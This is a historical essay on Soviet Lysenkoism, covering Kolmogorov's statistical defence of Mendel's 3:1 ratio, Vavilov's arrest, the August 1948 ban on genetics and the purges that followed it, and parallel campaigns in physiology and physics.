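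Near the end of his speech, Vavilov proposed a second journal that would print general articles from different points of view, translations of the best foreign books, more conferences, experiments by both sides, and a rule that farms should adopt only methods that had passed exact tests. He said Soviet students were learning genetics from a translation of the 1932 edition of an American textbook and would not recognize many chapters of the 1939 edition. Most of his proposals would have restored things that Soviet geneticists had taken for granted ten years earlier.

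Lysenko denied that anyone was suppressing genetics and said the Mendelians could not cite one confirmed case. Kol'tsov had lost his institute six months earlier. I. M. Polyakov, who took a middle position, said he highly respected Vavilov as a scientist but criticized him for bowing "slavishly before foreign science".

The nearest thing to an official verdict appeared in *Pravda* on 7 December, in an article translated as *Towards the Advancement of Soviet Genetics* (Mitin, 1939). Mark Mitin, head of the Institute of Philosophy, praised Lysenko's practical results and theories but admitted that some of them still needed checking. He accepted that Mendel had discovered real regularities and that research on chromosomes was valuable, but he rejected the theory of the gene. He argued that if genes determined an animal's traits, a butterfly's egg would have to contain genes for the caterpillar,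 the chrysalis and the butterfly. A geneticist can agree, because the egg does contain the genes for every stage, and different ones are active at different times.

In his other, more damaging argument, Mitin wrote that "world science" was not a single thing, because science in class society develops through a struggle between advanced and backward tendencies. Vavilov had told the conference that he knew of no genetics manual anywhere that supported Lysenko. Mitin treated the manuals' agreement as a reason to suspect Vavilov of accepting foreign authorities uncritically.

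The openness of the debate impressed some people abroad. The American journal *Science & Society* printed the three speeches in its summer 1940 issue, and its editors hoped they would dispel reports of political pressure on Soviet geneticists. The introduction to the English version of Mitin's article listed rumours that Vavilov was under arrest or in a concentration camp and concluded that none had any basis in fact, but the police arrested him in August 1940.

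### Ermolaeva's peas

One dispute at the conference, over Mendel's 3:1 ratio, was unusually easy to test. Lysenko accepted that hybrids give this ratio on average but called it "statistical, not biological". He thought each hybrid plant would produce its own ratio, depending on its nature and how it had grown. He told the conference that he had first denied Mendel's law in print without doing any experiments, and that his colleagues had since done several that confirmed his opinion.

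N. I. Ermolaeva published one of these experiments in Lysenko's journal in 1939. She had repeated two of Mendel's crosses, one for seed-coat colour, where greyish-brown is dominant over white, and one for the colour of the seed leaves inside the pea, where yellow is dominant over green. She listed 98 families for the first trait and 122 for the second, each the offspring of one self-fertilized hybrid. The ratio of dominant to recessive varied widely from family to family, and she concluded that Mendel's law was false.

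Serebrovsky showed the article to Andrei Kolmogorov, who had given probability theory its modern foundations in 1933. Kolmogorov published a reply in the Academy of Sciences' *Doklady* (reports) in 1940. Stark and Seneta (2011) reprint the family counts and go through his analysis in *A.N. Kolmogorov's defence of Mendelism*.

Kolmogorov's main point was that Mendel's law predicts the variation between families as well as the average. Each offspring of a hybrid has a ¾ chance of showing the dominant trait. In a family of *n* offspring, the expected number of dominants is ¾*n*, and the standard deviation, the typical chance error, is √(*n* × ¾ × ¼). Dividing a family's deviation from the expected number by this standard deviation allows large and small families to be compared.

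The first family on Ermolaeva's list for seed coats had 17 dominant and 3 recessive offspring. That is nearly 6:1, which looks like a clear failure of the law. But with 20 offspring the expected number of dominants is 15 and the standard deviation is √(20 × ¾ × ¼) = √3.75 = 1.94. The family's deviation is (17 − 15) ÷ 1.94, or about 1.03 standard units. Here it is with three others from the same list:

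| Family | Dominant : recessive | Expected dominants | Standard deviation | Deviation in standard units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 : 3 | 15 | 1.94 | +1.03 |
| 3 | 15 : 5 | 15 | 1.94 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 : 11 | 16.5 | 2.03 | −2.71 |
| 20 | 26 : 7 | 24.75 | 2.49 | +0.50 |

Family 4 is the most surprising of these, but a family of 22 will have 11 or fewer dominants about once in a hundred times. A result that unlikely should therefore turn up about once among the 98 families on the list.

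If Mendel was right, the deviations should roughly follow the bell curve, with about 68% of families within one standard unit of the expected value and 32% outside it. For seed coats, 32 of the 98 families were outside, or 33%. For seed leaves Kolmogorov counted 38 of 123, or 31%. (There were really 122, because Ermolaeva's own tables disagreed.)

The data could easily have contradicted him. Suppose Lysenko was right and the true share of dominants varied from one hybrid to the next, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points around 75%. Families of 20 would also vary by chance, by about 10 points, and nearly 60% of them would fall more than one standard unit from the expected value.

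The combined totals also fit Mendel's law. The 98 seed-coat families had 939 dominant and 336 recessive offspring, a ratio of 2.8:1. The law predicts 956 dominants out of 1,275, with a standard deviation of 15.5, so the observed count is 1.1 standard deviations below the prediction. The seed-leaf families had 2,104 dominants and 742 recessives, which puts the dominant count 1.3 standard deviations below the prediction. Chance alone produces gaps at least this large about a quarter of the time for the seed-coat total and a fifth of the time for the seed-leaf total.

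Ermolaeva's test of Mendel's law was too strict. She treated it as a disproof that a considerable share of families fell more than one standard deviation from the 3:1 ratio. Kolmogorov found this strange, because Mendel's theory requires about a third of families to fall that far away. She even marked a batch of 157 dominants and 44 recessives as inconsistent with the law, although it was only about one standard deviation from 3:1.

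Lysenko replied in the *Doklady* that he did not feel competent to follow the mathematics, and that as a biologist he did not care whether Mendel had been a good mathematician. He wrote that Kolmogorov's article had nothing to do with biology. But Ermolaeva had counted peas and claimed that the totals contradicted Mendel, and checking her claim required working out which totals Mendel's theory allowed.

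Ernst Kolman, a Marxist philosopher who had been in charge of science for the Moscow party committee, wrote a longer reply, which Lysenko submitted to the journal for him. Kolman cited a textbook by the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, who had written that the results of crossing peas were compatible with Mendel's hypothesis. Kolman objected that compatibility does not prove a theory, because the same data may be compatible with other theories. He was right, and Kolmogorov's description of the peas as a "brilliant confirmation" was a little too strong. But this does not help Ermolaeva, because if her data were compatible with Mendel's law, they could not refute it. Kolman also correctly noted that the seed-leaf families tended to have slightly fewer dominants than the theory predicted.

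Neither reply identified the real weaknesses in Kolmogorov's paper. Besides counting the families outside one unit, he had used a test of his own, now called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the theoretical one. Stark and Seneta found several problems with this:

- The test assumes continuous measurements, such as heights. Counts of peas come in whole numbers, and several families had identical results.
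- Many families were too small for the bell curve to be a good approximation. Half of the seed-coat families had fewer than 12 offspring.
- Kolmogorov did not look for mistakes in the experiment. One seed-coat family had 17 recessives and no dominants, which would happen by chance about once in 17 billion families. Its parent was almost certainly not a hybrid.
- They could not reproduce his figures. He gave the test statistic as 0.82 for seed coats and 0.75 for seed leaves, and they got 0.66 and 1.00. A value would have to exceed about 1.36 to count against Mendel at the usual 5% level.

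Stark and Seneta then repeated the analysis with a more suitable test. They kept only families with at least 20 offspring and left out one suspicious family of 50 dominants and no recessives. If Mendel's law holds, the squares of the deviations should add up to roughly the number of families. The total was 20.6 for 13 seed-coat families and 90.2 for 75 seed-leaf families. Both are higher than expected, but chance would produce totals at least that large about 9% and 11% of the time, so neither is strong evidence against 3:1.

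Keeping only 13 of the 98 seed-coat families weakens the test. The result also depends partly on which of Ermolaeva's tables is used. Her summary table for seed leaves gives 2,023 dominants and 745 recessives, and chance would produce a departure that large from Mendel's 3:1 ratio only about 2% of the time. But that table has copying errors and includes a batch with a family of ten recessives and no dominants. Stark and Seneta conclude that these data support Mendel less strongly than Kolmogorov claimed, and that lapses in the experiment could explain at least some of the discrepancies. Breeders and geneticists around the world had been getting the same ratio for 40 years, so the case for Mendel's law did not depend on these peas alone.

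### Why the refutation made no difference

Kolmogorov had published in one of the country's leading scientific journals, using data from Lysenko's own side, and he kept his post. In that sense, open criticism and empirical tests still worked in 1940.

But nobody who made decisions about biology had to take notice of a journal article. Lysenko ran the Agricultural Academy, and the Commissariat of Agriculture had already ordered breeding stations to use his methods. Only Stalin or the party leadership could have replaced him, and they judged him by his promises of grain. The one practical conclusion they might have drawn from a 3:1 ratio was that breeding takes several generations, an answer they already disliked.

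Officials could no longer easily get a different view from the government's own specialists. An official who wanted advice on Kolmogorov's paper would naturally have turned to Lysenko, the president of the Agricultural Academy. The geneticists who could have explained the paper had lost their posts or were at risk of losing them, and Vavilov was in prison by the time Lysenko's and Kolman's replies appeared in the issue of 30 September 1940.

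### Vavilov's arrest and the plant institute

Borinskaya and colleagues say that the complaint to Molotov prompted Vavilov's arrest. Kirpichnikov describes denunciations of Vavilov that began to accumulate in the late 1920s, well before genetics became a political issue. They came from Kol' and Shlykov, two botanists at Vavilov's plant institute who disliked him, and from another colleague, Yakushkin. Shlykov reportedly sent another one shortly before the arrest. The two accounts are compatible, because the old denunciations gave the police material for a case and the quarrel with Lysenko had cost Vavilov the official support that might have protected him.

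A court sentenced Vavilov to death in 1941. The authorities later commuted the sentence to imprisonment, and he starved to death in a Saratov prison in early 1943. Georgii Karpechenko, a geneticist whom Lysenko had accused along with Vavilov during the purge, also died.

Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics. Iohann Eichfeld, a former student of Vavilov's who had sided with Lysenko, took over the plant institute and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, at least 10 of its leading researchers were shot or died in prison, 12 more spent many years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs after Vavilov's arrest. They say the list is far from complete.

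These losses are easier to connect with genetics than the 12 deaths at the Agricultural Academy. The connection is clearest for the dismissals, which removed one side of a scientific dispute from one institute, and less certain for the arrests, some of which may have been part of the general terror. Borinskaya and colleagues point out that the plant institute alone lost more people than all of German biology did under the Nazis. They count 2 German biologists murdered and 39 dismissed for political or racial reasons. The Soviet figures add up to at least 48, although the two lists may not have used the same criteria.

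Even after the arrest, Prezent and Lysenko were calling for a ban on genetics. The German invasion in June 1941 interrupted their campaign before they got one. Schools and universities went on teaching the subject, and the geneticists who still had laboratories kept working.

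## Postwar criticism and the ban of August 1948

The position of genetics improved somewhat after the war. In July 1945 the Academy of Sciences got a new president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, whose brother Nikolai had starved to death in prison two years earlier. The biologist Zhores Medvedev (2003) writes in *Stalin och Lysenko* that Stalin chose him from a list of 22 candidates, but that scientists saw the choice as a sign that the persecution was over. In December the Academy's leaders protested against Lysenko's election to its governing body, the Presidium, because his scientific reputation was poor.

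### Criticism returns

Biologists in many fields, including plant breeders, wrote to the party's Central Committee to complain that Lysenko could not tolerate criticism and used his administrative power against opponents. One of them, the wheat geneticist Anton Zhebrak, worked in the Committee's propaganda department in 1945 and 1946 and argued that Lysenko's monopoly was damaging the reputation of Soviet science among the Western Allies. Kojevnikov (1998), in *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*, adds that Zhebrak wanted the Academy to open a second institute of genetics with himself as director. He did not get the post, but in 1946 the Academy elected another geneticist, Nikolai Dubinin, over Lysenko's opposition and began planning an institute for him. Lysenko had run the existing institute since Vavilov's arrest, so a second one would have given geneticists posts that he did not control.

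Foreign scientists were asking questions too. More than 100 of them received invitations to the Academy's 220th anniversary in June 1945, and it was then that Vavilov's friends abroad finally learned what had happened to him. In 1946 Dobzhansky, by then a leading geneticist in the United States, translated Lysenko's book *Heredity and Its Variability* so that his colleagues could judge it themselves. One reviewer found in it "a mixture of logical and illogical methods and procedures". This contact soon weakened as a campaign against servility to the West cut Soviet scientists off from most Western journals and new "courts of honour" tried researchers for unpatriotic conduct.

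At home, however, the party was encouraging scientists to argue. Kojevnikov describes a campaign for "creative discussions" that started with a meeting of philosophers in June 1947. Officials wanted scholars to expose one another's mistakes and admit their own, as party members did at their meetings. Siegelbaum, in *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, notes that the main Soviet philosophical journal printed an article critical of Lysenko that year.

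Lysenko then gave biologists a new reason to oppose him on 4 November 1947, when he denied in the newspaper *Literaturnaia gazeta* that members of the same species compete. In Darwin's theory, a species produces more young than can survive, so its members compete for food, light and space, and those with useful inherited differences leave more offspring. Lysenko thought that organisms adapted directly to their surroundings and that natural selection played little part. Botanists and zoologists who had never worked on genes could see what was wrong with this. The evolutionist Ivan Schmalhausen, the plant physiologist Dmitrii Sabinin and two colleagues replied in the same newspaper on 29 November.

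Biologists also criticized Lysenko at conferences at Moscow University in November and February and at the Academy of Sciences in December. The February conference lasted a week and included about 40 papers. Zinovy Beletsky, who headed the university's philosophy department, later complained that all of them attacked Lysenko. According to his speech in the verbatim record of the August session, the biologists had also warned his department of consequences if it sided with Lysenko. It did so anyway, and the geneticist Sos Alikhanian asked the university to review the department's staff. The university council agreed, but nothing came of it.

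Beletsky was not a neutral witness. The introduction to an English translation of his speech, Beletsky (1948), describes him as a militant believer in Lysenkoism from the start. But if his account is roughly right, the biologists at Moscow University were strong enough in early 1948 to threaten other people's posts, and some were willing to do so.

The most important critic was Yuri Zhdanov, a chemist of 28 or 29 who ran the Central Committee's science section and whose father, Andrei, was the Politburo member in charge of ideology. On 10 April 1948 he lectured party propagandists on disputes about Darwinism. He described geneticists and Lysenkoists as two schools of Soviet biology, both with real achievements and both prone to extremes. He said Lysenko had started as a pathbreaker but had done direct damage by suppressing other approaches, and that the party should get rid of monopolies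 in every field of research. Zhdanov stressed that this was his personal opinion, but his office was bound to make it sound like more than that.

### Branched wheat

Stalin had already taken Lysenko's side five months earlier, in a private letter that was mostly about wheat. In 1946 he had received sheaves of an unusual Georgian variety whose branched ears hold many more grains than normal ones. At the end of December he gave some of the seed to Lysenko, who promised to "retrain" it into a useful crop within two or three years.

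Large ears did not guarantee a high yield, because yield also depends on the number of ears in a field. Medvedev explains that branched wheat needs rich soil and much wider spacing. If an ear holds three times as much grain but the plant takes up three times as much ground, the yield per hectare stays the same. The plants were also prone to disease, and their flour contained too little gluten for bread. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to grow the wheat commercially had failed.

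On 27 October 1947 Lysenko sent Stalin a report on the first harvest. The wheat had yielded 500 kg per hectare at Odessa, half the regional average, and between 400 and 3,000 kg at Lysenko's own station near Moscow. Frost had destroyed the crop at Omsk. Borinskaya and colleagues write that he nevertheless promised Stalin 15,000 kg per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800 kg and reached 2,000 kg only in exceptionally good conditions. Medvedev puts the promise at 10,000 kg in 1948, still more than three times Lysenko's best result, with 100,000 hectares under the crop by 1951.

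Most of the letter concerned the geneticists. Lysenko told Stalin that capitalist countries used Mendelian genetics to support eugenics and racism and did not develop it for farming. He asked for administrative measures to favour Michurinist biology in research and teaching. The link with eugenics was real in some countries, but the claim about farming was false. American farmers were growing hybrid maize on a large scale, as Vavilov had told the October 1939 conference in Lysenko's presence.

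Stalin replied four days later. He blamed the poor harvest on the choice of sites, saying Odessa was too dry and Moscow had too little sun, and suggested planting near Kiev or in western Ukraine. He also wrote that Michurin's view was the only scientific one, that "the future belongs to Michurin," and that people who denied the inheritance of acquired characteristics did not deserve much discussion.

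The advice about sites was reasonable, since a southern wheat might well do better somewhere warm and moist, and a trial near Kiev could have tested this. But the exchange also shows how little an accurate report could achieve. Lysenko seems to have given Stalin the bad yields plainly, and in November Stalin circulated the report to the whole Politburo, but he took the figures as a reason to move the experiment. Lysenko sowed a larger area in 1948, and that crop failed too, though this time the newspapers did not mention it.

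Circumstances outside biology helped Lysenko. Another famine had killed about two million people after the war, so the government again wanted a miracle crop and someone to blame. Once the Cold War began, support from foreign colleagues made a geneticist look disloyal, and Zhebrak's argument about Western opinion worked against him. Historians disagree about how much these pressures mattered compared with Stalin's own belief in Lamarckism.

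Scholars also disagree about whether the geneticists could have won. Borinskaya and colleagues think that Lysenko was certain to win. Kojevnikov emphasizes that the results of the "creative discussions" were open and depended on how well each side played its part. Stalin's letter shows that he favoured Lysenko in October 1947. Yet party officials continued to allow criticism of Lysenko for months afterwards, so they either did not know about the letter or did not treat it as an order.

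### The appeal to Stalin

Nobody had invited Lysenko to Yuri Zhdanov's lecture. Kojevnikov says Lysenko listened to it in secret, while Medvedev says the philosopher Mark Mitin passed him the text. On 17 April Lysenko complained to Stalin and Andrei Zhdanov, presenting himself as a loyal scientist under attack from biologists and an inexperienced official. After several weeks without an answer, he offered the minister of agriculture his resignation as president of the Agricultural Academy. The party leadership controlled that appointment, so the minister could not accept the resignation and the question had to go to the Politburo.

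Stalin raised the lecture at a meeting on 31 May. Viacheslav Malyshev, a minister who attended, wrote in his diary that Stalin allowed no room in the party for personal opinions. Stalin admitted that Lysenko had made mistakes as a scientist and as a man and needed supervision, but said that destroying him would be doing the work of people like Zhebrak. Dmitrii Shepilov, Zhdanov's superior, recalled harsher words in his memoirs, including a demand to crush the country's "Morganists", as Lysenko's side called the followers of Morgan. The diary is probably better evidence of what Stalin said, but his aim is the same in both accounts.

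Andrei Zhdanov's staff began drafting a Central Committee resolution on biology, but Stalin decided that Lysenko should present the case himself at a meeting of scientists. This would make the ruling seem to come from biologists. On 15 July the Politburo approved the plan and agreed to add more of Lysenko's supporters to the Agricultural Academy, which gained 35 new full members by appointment.

Kojevnikov compares the plan with a party congress. Party members could argue before the vote, but anyone who continued afterwards was guilty of forming a faction. The organizers secured their majority beforehand, as they would for a congress. They moved fast, told few opponents, and left out the Academy of Sciences, which had at least as good a claim to judge questions of biological theory. During the preparations, geneticists from many countries met in Stockholm from 7 to 14 July for their first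 congress since the war. Muller told them in his presidential address that fighting Lysenkoism was one of their main tasks.

### Stalin's corrections

Malenkov, the Politburo member now handling the matter, sent Lysenko's draft to Stalin on 23 July. On the evening of 27 July, Stalin spent about an hour at the Kremlin explaining his changes to Malenkov and Lysenko. Lysenko kept the marked copy in his office for years and showed it to visitors. The historians Vladimir Esakov and Kirill Rossianov found it in the party archive in the early 1990s, and Medvedev summarizes their findings.

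Stalin had gone through all 49 pages of Lysenko's report. He removed the word "Soviet" from the title, which became "On the Situation in Biological Science", and cut a section on the false foundations of bourgeois biology. Beside Lysenko's claim that all science is class science, he wrote in the margin, "Ha-ha-ha … And mathematics? And Darwin?" Elsewhere he replaced "bourgeois" with other words, so that "bourgeois genetics" became "reactionary genetics". He asked about Weismann next to a passage attacking Morgan and Johannsen, and Lysenko's team quickly added twelve paragraphs against Weismann.

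Stalin's marginal note was a good objection. A rule that class determines the truth of a theory would have counted against Lysenko too, because he claimed to be the true heir of Darwin, a wealthy Englishman. The note also contradicted Mitin, who had argued in 1939 that there was no single "world science". But Stalin did not apply the same scepticism to Lysenko's biology. He added a statement to the report that in the disputes of the early twentieth century the Lamarckians "were closer to the truth" than Weismann's followers, which appears in the English edition, *Soviet Biology* (Lysenko, 1950).

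The published text still opposes Soviet to Western science, although Medvedev says that Stalin removed this false opposition. It has a section called "Two Worlds, Two Ideologies in Biology" and sets a new Soviet biology against reactionary biologists abroad. Stalin had changed the charge against genetics from serving the wrong class to being unscientific, but this made little practical difference to the geneticists.

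### Eight speakers out of 56

About 700 people attended the session, which opened at the Ministry of Agriculture on the evening of 31 July. They included agronomists, livestock specialists, machinery experts and economists as well as biologists. Lysenko read his report, and the next day he took participants to his experimental station to see the branched wheat. He did not mention Stalin's approval. Over the following week, 56 people spoke in the debate, and eight of them defended genetics.

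The first of the eight was Iosif Rapoport, who worked on mutations caused by chemicals. He had heard about the session only by chance and had trouble getting into the building. Lysenko's report had accused geneticists of believing in an immortal hereditary substance that nothing in the body or its surroundings could affect. Rapoport answered that chemicals could now produce hereditary changes thousands of times more often than before, and that they changed germ cells as often as body cells. He concluded that outside influences could change the hereditary material and that breeders could use this. He added that nobody had yet seen a gene, but that many scientists had also refused to believe in the viruses that attack bacteria until better microscopes showed them.

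Someone in the audience asked Rapoport about acquired characteristics. He replied that each gene seemed to correspond to one enzyme, a molecule that drives a particular chemical reaction in the cell, as recent experiments on bacteria and fungi had shown. A poison that blocks the enzyme can change how the organism looks or works, but it leaves the gene intact, so the offspring make the enzyme normally. They inherit the change only if a mutation has altered the gene itself. His answer clearly explained why most effects of the environment are not inherited, and later work has confirmed its main idea.

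Rapoport also said that hybrid maize could yield 25% more and that Soviet farms were making too little use of it. The next speaker, G. A. Babadzhanian, who directed a plant genetics institute in Armenia, called mutations in fruit flies useless changes in a useless creature, and the audience applauded. When he accused the geneticists of offering only promises, Rapoport shouted back that Lysenko's side had promised new varieties in two years, had failed to produce them and had never admitted it.

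The other seven argued in different ways. Alikhanian and Zhebrak warned that a ban would harm agriculture. Boris Zavadovsky, who had argued against Lamarckism among fellow Marxists in the 1920s, pointed out that farms had sown millions of hectares with geneticists' wheat and rye. The botanist Petr Zhukovsky offered to accept Lysenko's method if it worked in practice, and asked for a free discussion elsewhere. Vasilii Nemchinov, a statistician who headed the Timiryazev Agricultural Academy in Moscow, defended colleagues whom Lysenko's supporters had attacked. I. M. Polyakov, who had taken a middle position in 1939, sided with the geneticists this time.

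Schmalhausen, whom Lysenko had singled out as a leading advocate of bourgeois science, explained that mutations supply the differences among organisms, and that natural selection preserves the differences suited to the conditions of life. In his account, the environment is essential to evolution even though it does not produce the changes an organism needs. He also showed that Prezent and his associates did not understand the biology they were attacking.

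These speeches by a few opponents may have helped the organizers by making the session look like a real debate. Nikolai Nuzhdin, one of Lysenko's supporters, said the discussion had ended at the conference of October 1939 and that the geneticists had since been engaged in factional struggle. But the 1939 conference had not banned anything, and Lysenko had denied at the time that anyone was suppressing genetics.

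Some of those who spoke for Lysenko must have known better. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov's, had used genetic methods to breed a productive, rust-resistant wheat, but he told the session that his work was based on Michurinist biology. He had good reason to say this if he wanted to keep working, but a success for genetics now counted as evidence for Lysenko.

*Pravda* printed the report on 4 August. On 7 August, the last day of the session, it printed a letter from Yuri Zhdanov repenting of his lecture. Lysenko opened his closing speech by saying that someone had asked him about the party's attitude. He answered, in the translation *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), that "the Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it." The audience, which had no way to check this, stood and applauded. According to Medvedev, the Committee had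 made no such decision, and Stalin had told Lysenko to say that it had.

Lysenko then presented tomatoes in reply to Zhukovsky, who had doubted that grafting could create hybrids and had suggested that stray pollen explained the apparent ones. Lysenko described a graft between a variety with potato-like leaves and red fruit and another with ordinary cut leaves and yellow fruit. Most of the plants grown from the first variety's seed were unchanged, but six had cut leaves, and several of those six had yellow fruit. He argued that stray pollen could not be responsible, because a cross between the two varieties always gives red fruit in the first generation.

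This argument depends on Mendel's rule of dominance, although Lysenko was rejecting Mendelism. It does show that a simple cross between two pure varieties cannot explain the yellow fruit. But a few seeds of the second variety in the wrong packet would give cut leaves and yellow fruit, and stray pollen would give cut leaves and red fruit. Together they could account for the cut leaves and for plants with fruit of a single colour, but not for another plant he showed, which had ripe red and yellow fruit on the same cluster. As in 1939, he did not give the total number of plants or mention covering the flowers.

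Lysenko's criticism of the geneticists' record was better founded. Zhebrak and others had used a chemical, colchicine, to double the number of chromosomes in wheat, millet and buckwheat. Lysenko said that, by their own account, most of the new plants yielded poorly and were not ready for farms. But he drew a much broader conclusion, telling the session that Mendelian genetics relied on chance at every step and that "science is the enemy of chance." He said physics and chemistry had become exact by getting rid of chance.

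Physics still relied on chance. No one can predict when a particular radium atom will decay, but a physicist can say very accurately how many atoms in a gram will decay in an hour. The 3:1 ratio in peas works the same way, as Kolmogorov had shown using data from Lysenko's own side. In practice, a researcher who refuses to consider chance cannot tell whether a variety is better or just happened to grow on a good plot.

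Zhukovsky, Alikhanian and Polyakov recanted at the same sitting. The other defenders of genetics recanted later, except Rapoport, who refused. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years. Zhukovsky told his student Medvedev that he had made "a Brest-Litovsk peace with Lysenko", a reference to the 1918 treaty in which the Bolsheviks gave up vast territories to Germany to survive. The session ended with a letter that thanked Stalin as "our dear leader and teacher", from which Time took the headline *Dear Teacher*.

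### Enforcement

The party's Secretariat began replacing the heads of institutions on 9 August. At the Timiryazev Academy, it replaced Nemchinov with Vsevolod Stoletov, a supporter of Lysenko. Prezent took over the biology faculty at Moscow University and the Darwinism department at Leningrad University. Schmalhausen lost his chair at Moscow. Stoletov also edited the record of the session, and the publisher printed 200,000 copies of it by the end of the month.

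On 23 August the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered the dismissal of everyone who had "actively fought against Michurinists" and failed to educate students in the new doctrine. He also told the heads of universities and colleges to rebuild their teaching and research around the doctrine, so the order also affected teachers who had stayed out of the dispute. The Timiryazev Academy dismissed Zhebrak and also Konstantinov, who had calculated in 1935 how little vernalization added to yields. Lysenko became head of its genetics department. Chetverikov, who had rebuilt his career at Gorki University after his exile, resigned because he could not give up genetics.

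Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an Academy commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers dismissed in the autumn of 1948, including 66 professors. Kojevnikov, using party archives, reports that the ministry removed more than 100 professors and the Secretariat removed a dozen directors. The two counts roughly agree if Kojevnikov's "professors" include more junior teachers. These documented dismissals are far fewer than the 3,000 biologists fired or imprisoned that popular accounts often report.

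Neither count is complete. More than 50 people lost their positions in the Siberian town of Tomsk alone, and Strunnikov estimated that several thousand in all were dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership. The figure of 3,000 could be a reasonable guess at this wider group, but some of them kept a job at a lower rank. The word "imprisoned" is harder to justify, because the arrests and executions that Borinskaya and colleagues describe date from before the war, and the usual penalty after the session was the loss of a post. The popular figure may therefore combine two periods.

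Losing a post could still be devastating. The mycologist Konstantin Murashinskii, who refused to accept the session's results, killed himself in Omsk after his opponents accused him of fascism. Sabinin, one of the four who had answered Lysenko in the newspaper, and Aleksandr Promptov, a founder of Soviet research on animal behaviour, also killed themselves. Many more biologists kept their jobs by publicly renouncing views they still held, and no one has counted them.

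The Academy of Sciences was treated less harshly but still had to make concessions when its Presidium met from 24 to 26 August. Sergei Vavilov, who chaired the meeting, opened by criticizing the Academy for trying to stay neutral between the two schools. The physiologist Leon Orbeli, who was in charge of biology, would not repent convincingly, and the Presidium replaced him with Aleksandr Oparin, a supporter of Lysenko. In its resolution, translated as *Party Control of Science* (USSR Academy of Sciences, 1948), the Presidium confessed that the Academy had supported "formal-genetic pseudo-science" in several named institutes and ordered its biologists to reorganize their work.

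Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences and Nikolai Vavilov's brother, called it all "so sad and shameful" in his diary. In return for the public surrender, the authorities let the Academy carry out its own purge, and it lost a smaller share of its staff than the universities did. He probably could not have saved genetics by refusing, and a successor might have dismissed more people. But the country's most respected scientific body had now endorsed the doctrine, so an outsider seeking a second opinion there would have got the same answer as at the Agricultural Academy.

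The authorities withdrew and destroyed several textbooks, including works by Schmalhausen and his fellow evolutionist Aleksandr Paramonov. Kaftanov also wanted to remove biology books from public libraries, but Kojevnikov found that the Secretariat turned him down, so some copies probably survived there. Laboratories destroyed their mutant strains, which were harder to replace than books because a strain of fruit flies lasts only as long as someone keeps breeding it. A laboratory that wanted to start again would need living flies from elsewhere, like the cultures Muller had brought to Moscow in 1922.

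## Physics, linguistics and other countries compared, 1948 to 1956

The August session of 1948 became a model for other fields. Between 1947 and 1952 Soviet scholars held dozens of official "discussions", from national conferences to institute meetings about a single textbook. The party later counted five of them as major successes: philosophy in 1947, biology in 1948, linguistics and physiology in 1950, and political economy in 1951. Kojevnikov argues that critics of the Soviet system singled out biology because it best fitted their picture of an ideological purge. Other fields are harder to classify. Linguists dropped a doctrine that had much in common with Lysenko's, physicists kept relativity and quantum theory, and physiologists replaced a dominant leader with a new orthodoxy.

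All these scholars answered to the same ruler as the geneticists, so their fields show how much outcomes could vary under him within a few years. The Soviet Union's allies allow the opposite comparison, of several governments dealing with the same doctrine.

### Cells from egg yolk

With the geneticists gone, Soviet biology accepted claims even stranger than Lysenko's. Olga Lepeshinskaia, an elderly biologist who had joined the party before the revolution and had known Lenin, said she had watched cells form from living matter without structure, such as egg yolk, although biologists had held since the 1850s that every cell comes from another cell. Gevork Boshian, a veterinary researcher, announced that viruses turn into bacteria, and that bacteria turn into viruses and antibiotics.

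In 1950 the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Medical Sciences held sessions on the study of cells and on microbiology. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, the sessions glorified these experiments and condemned some of the most important achievements in biology. Lepeshinskaia received a Stalin Prize that year.

Contamination was an obvious alternative explanation for both claims. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours, so a virus sample with one stray bacterium in the morning can be full of bacteria by evening. Similarly, a sample of yolk might already contain a few living cells that the observer has missed. An experimenter can check for stray bacteria by filtering them out of the sample and setting up a second batch of tubes with the same broth but no virus. If bacteria appear in both batches, they did not come from the virus. Louis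 Pasteur had used such controls in the 1860s against the idea that life arises in lifeless broth, and Kol'tsov had asked for a similar comparison with Pavlov's mice.

A biologist who accepted Lysenko's view of heredity had less reason to find such transformations absurd, and many of the people most likely to object had lost their posts in 1948. The ban on genetics therefore also weakened criticism in neighbouring fields.

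Physiology got its own official doctrine in the same summer. The Academy of Sciences had replaced Leon Orbeli as head of biology in August 1948, but he still ran the main institutes Pavlov had left. Yuri Zhdanov, who had kept his party post despite his lecture against Lysenko, spent about a year preparing a joint session of the two academies on Pavlov's legacy. It met from 28 June to 4 July 1950. Zhdanov later said he had wanted something more reasonable than the August session. Kojevnikov found in the party archives that Zhdanov also wanted to end Orbeli's monopoly, and that other pupils of Pavlov were willing to help in return for a share of the institutes.

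Zhdanov's official reason was strict faithfulness to Pavlov's teaching, although Pavlov's work had never been part of Marxist doctrine. Speakers attacked Orbeli for departing from that teaching, along with several physiologists and psychologists who had never followed it. In 1948 Zhdanov had said that the party should break up monopolies in every field, but removing Orbeli replaced one monopoly with another, because the same authorities chose who came next. Pavlov himself had publicly withdrawn a mistaken claim in 1927, yet by 1950, 14 years after his death, a physiologist could lose control of an institute for disagreeing with him.

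### The physics conference that never met

Relativity and quantum mechanics had troubled some Marxist philosophers for decades. In Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics, an experiment that fixes an electron's position rules out one that fixes its momentum, and there is no point in asking what both values were before anyone measured them. Critics took this to mean that matter depends on the observer, a view that Marxists condemned as "idealism".

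After the August session the campaign against idealism reached physics. *Time* reported that the authorities had until recently left physicists alone because they needed them for the atomic bomb, but that the *Literary Gazette* was now attacking them too. In November 1948 Kaftanov, the minister of higher education, and Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, drafted a request for a national conference on the problem. Having seen in August how much Lysenko gained by leaving the Academy out, Vavilov added its physicists to the list of participants. The party's Secretariat approved the conference and scheduled it for 21 to 26 March 1949.

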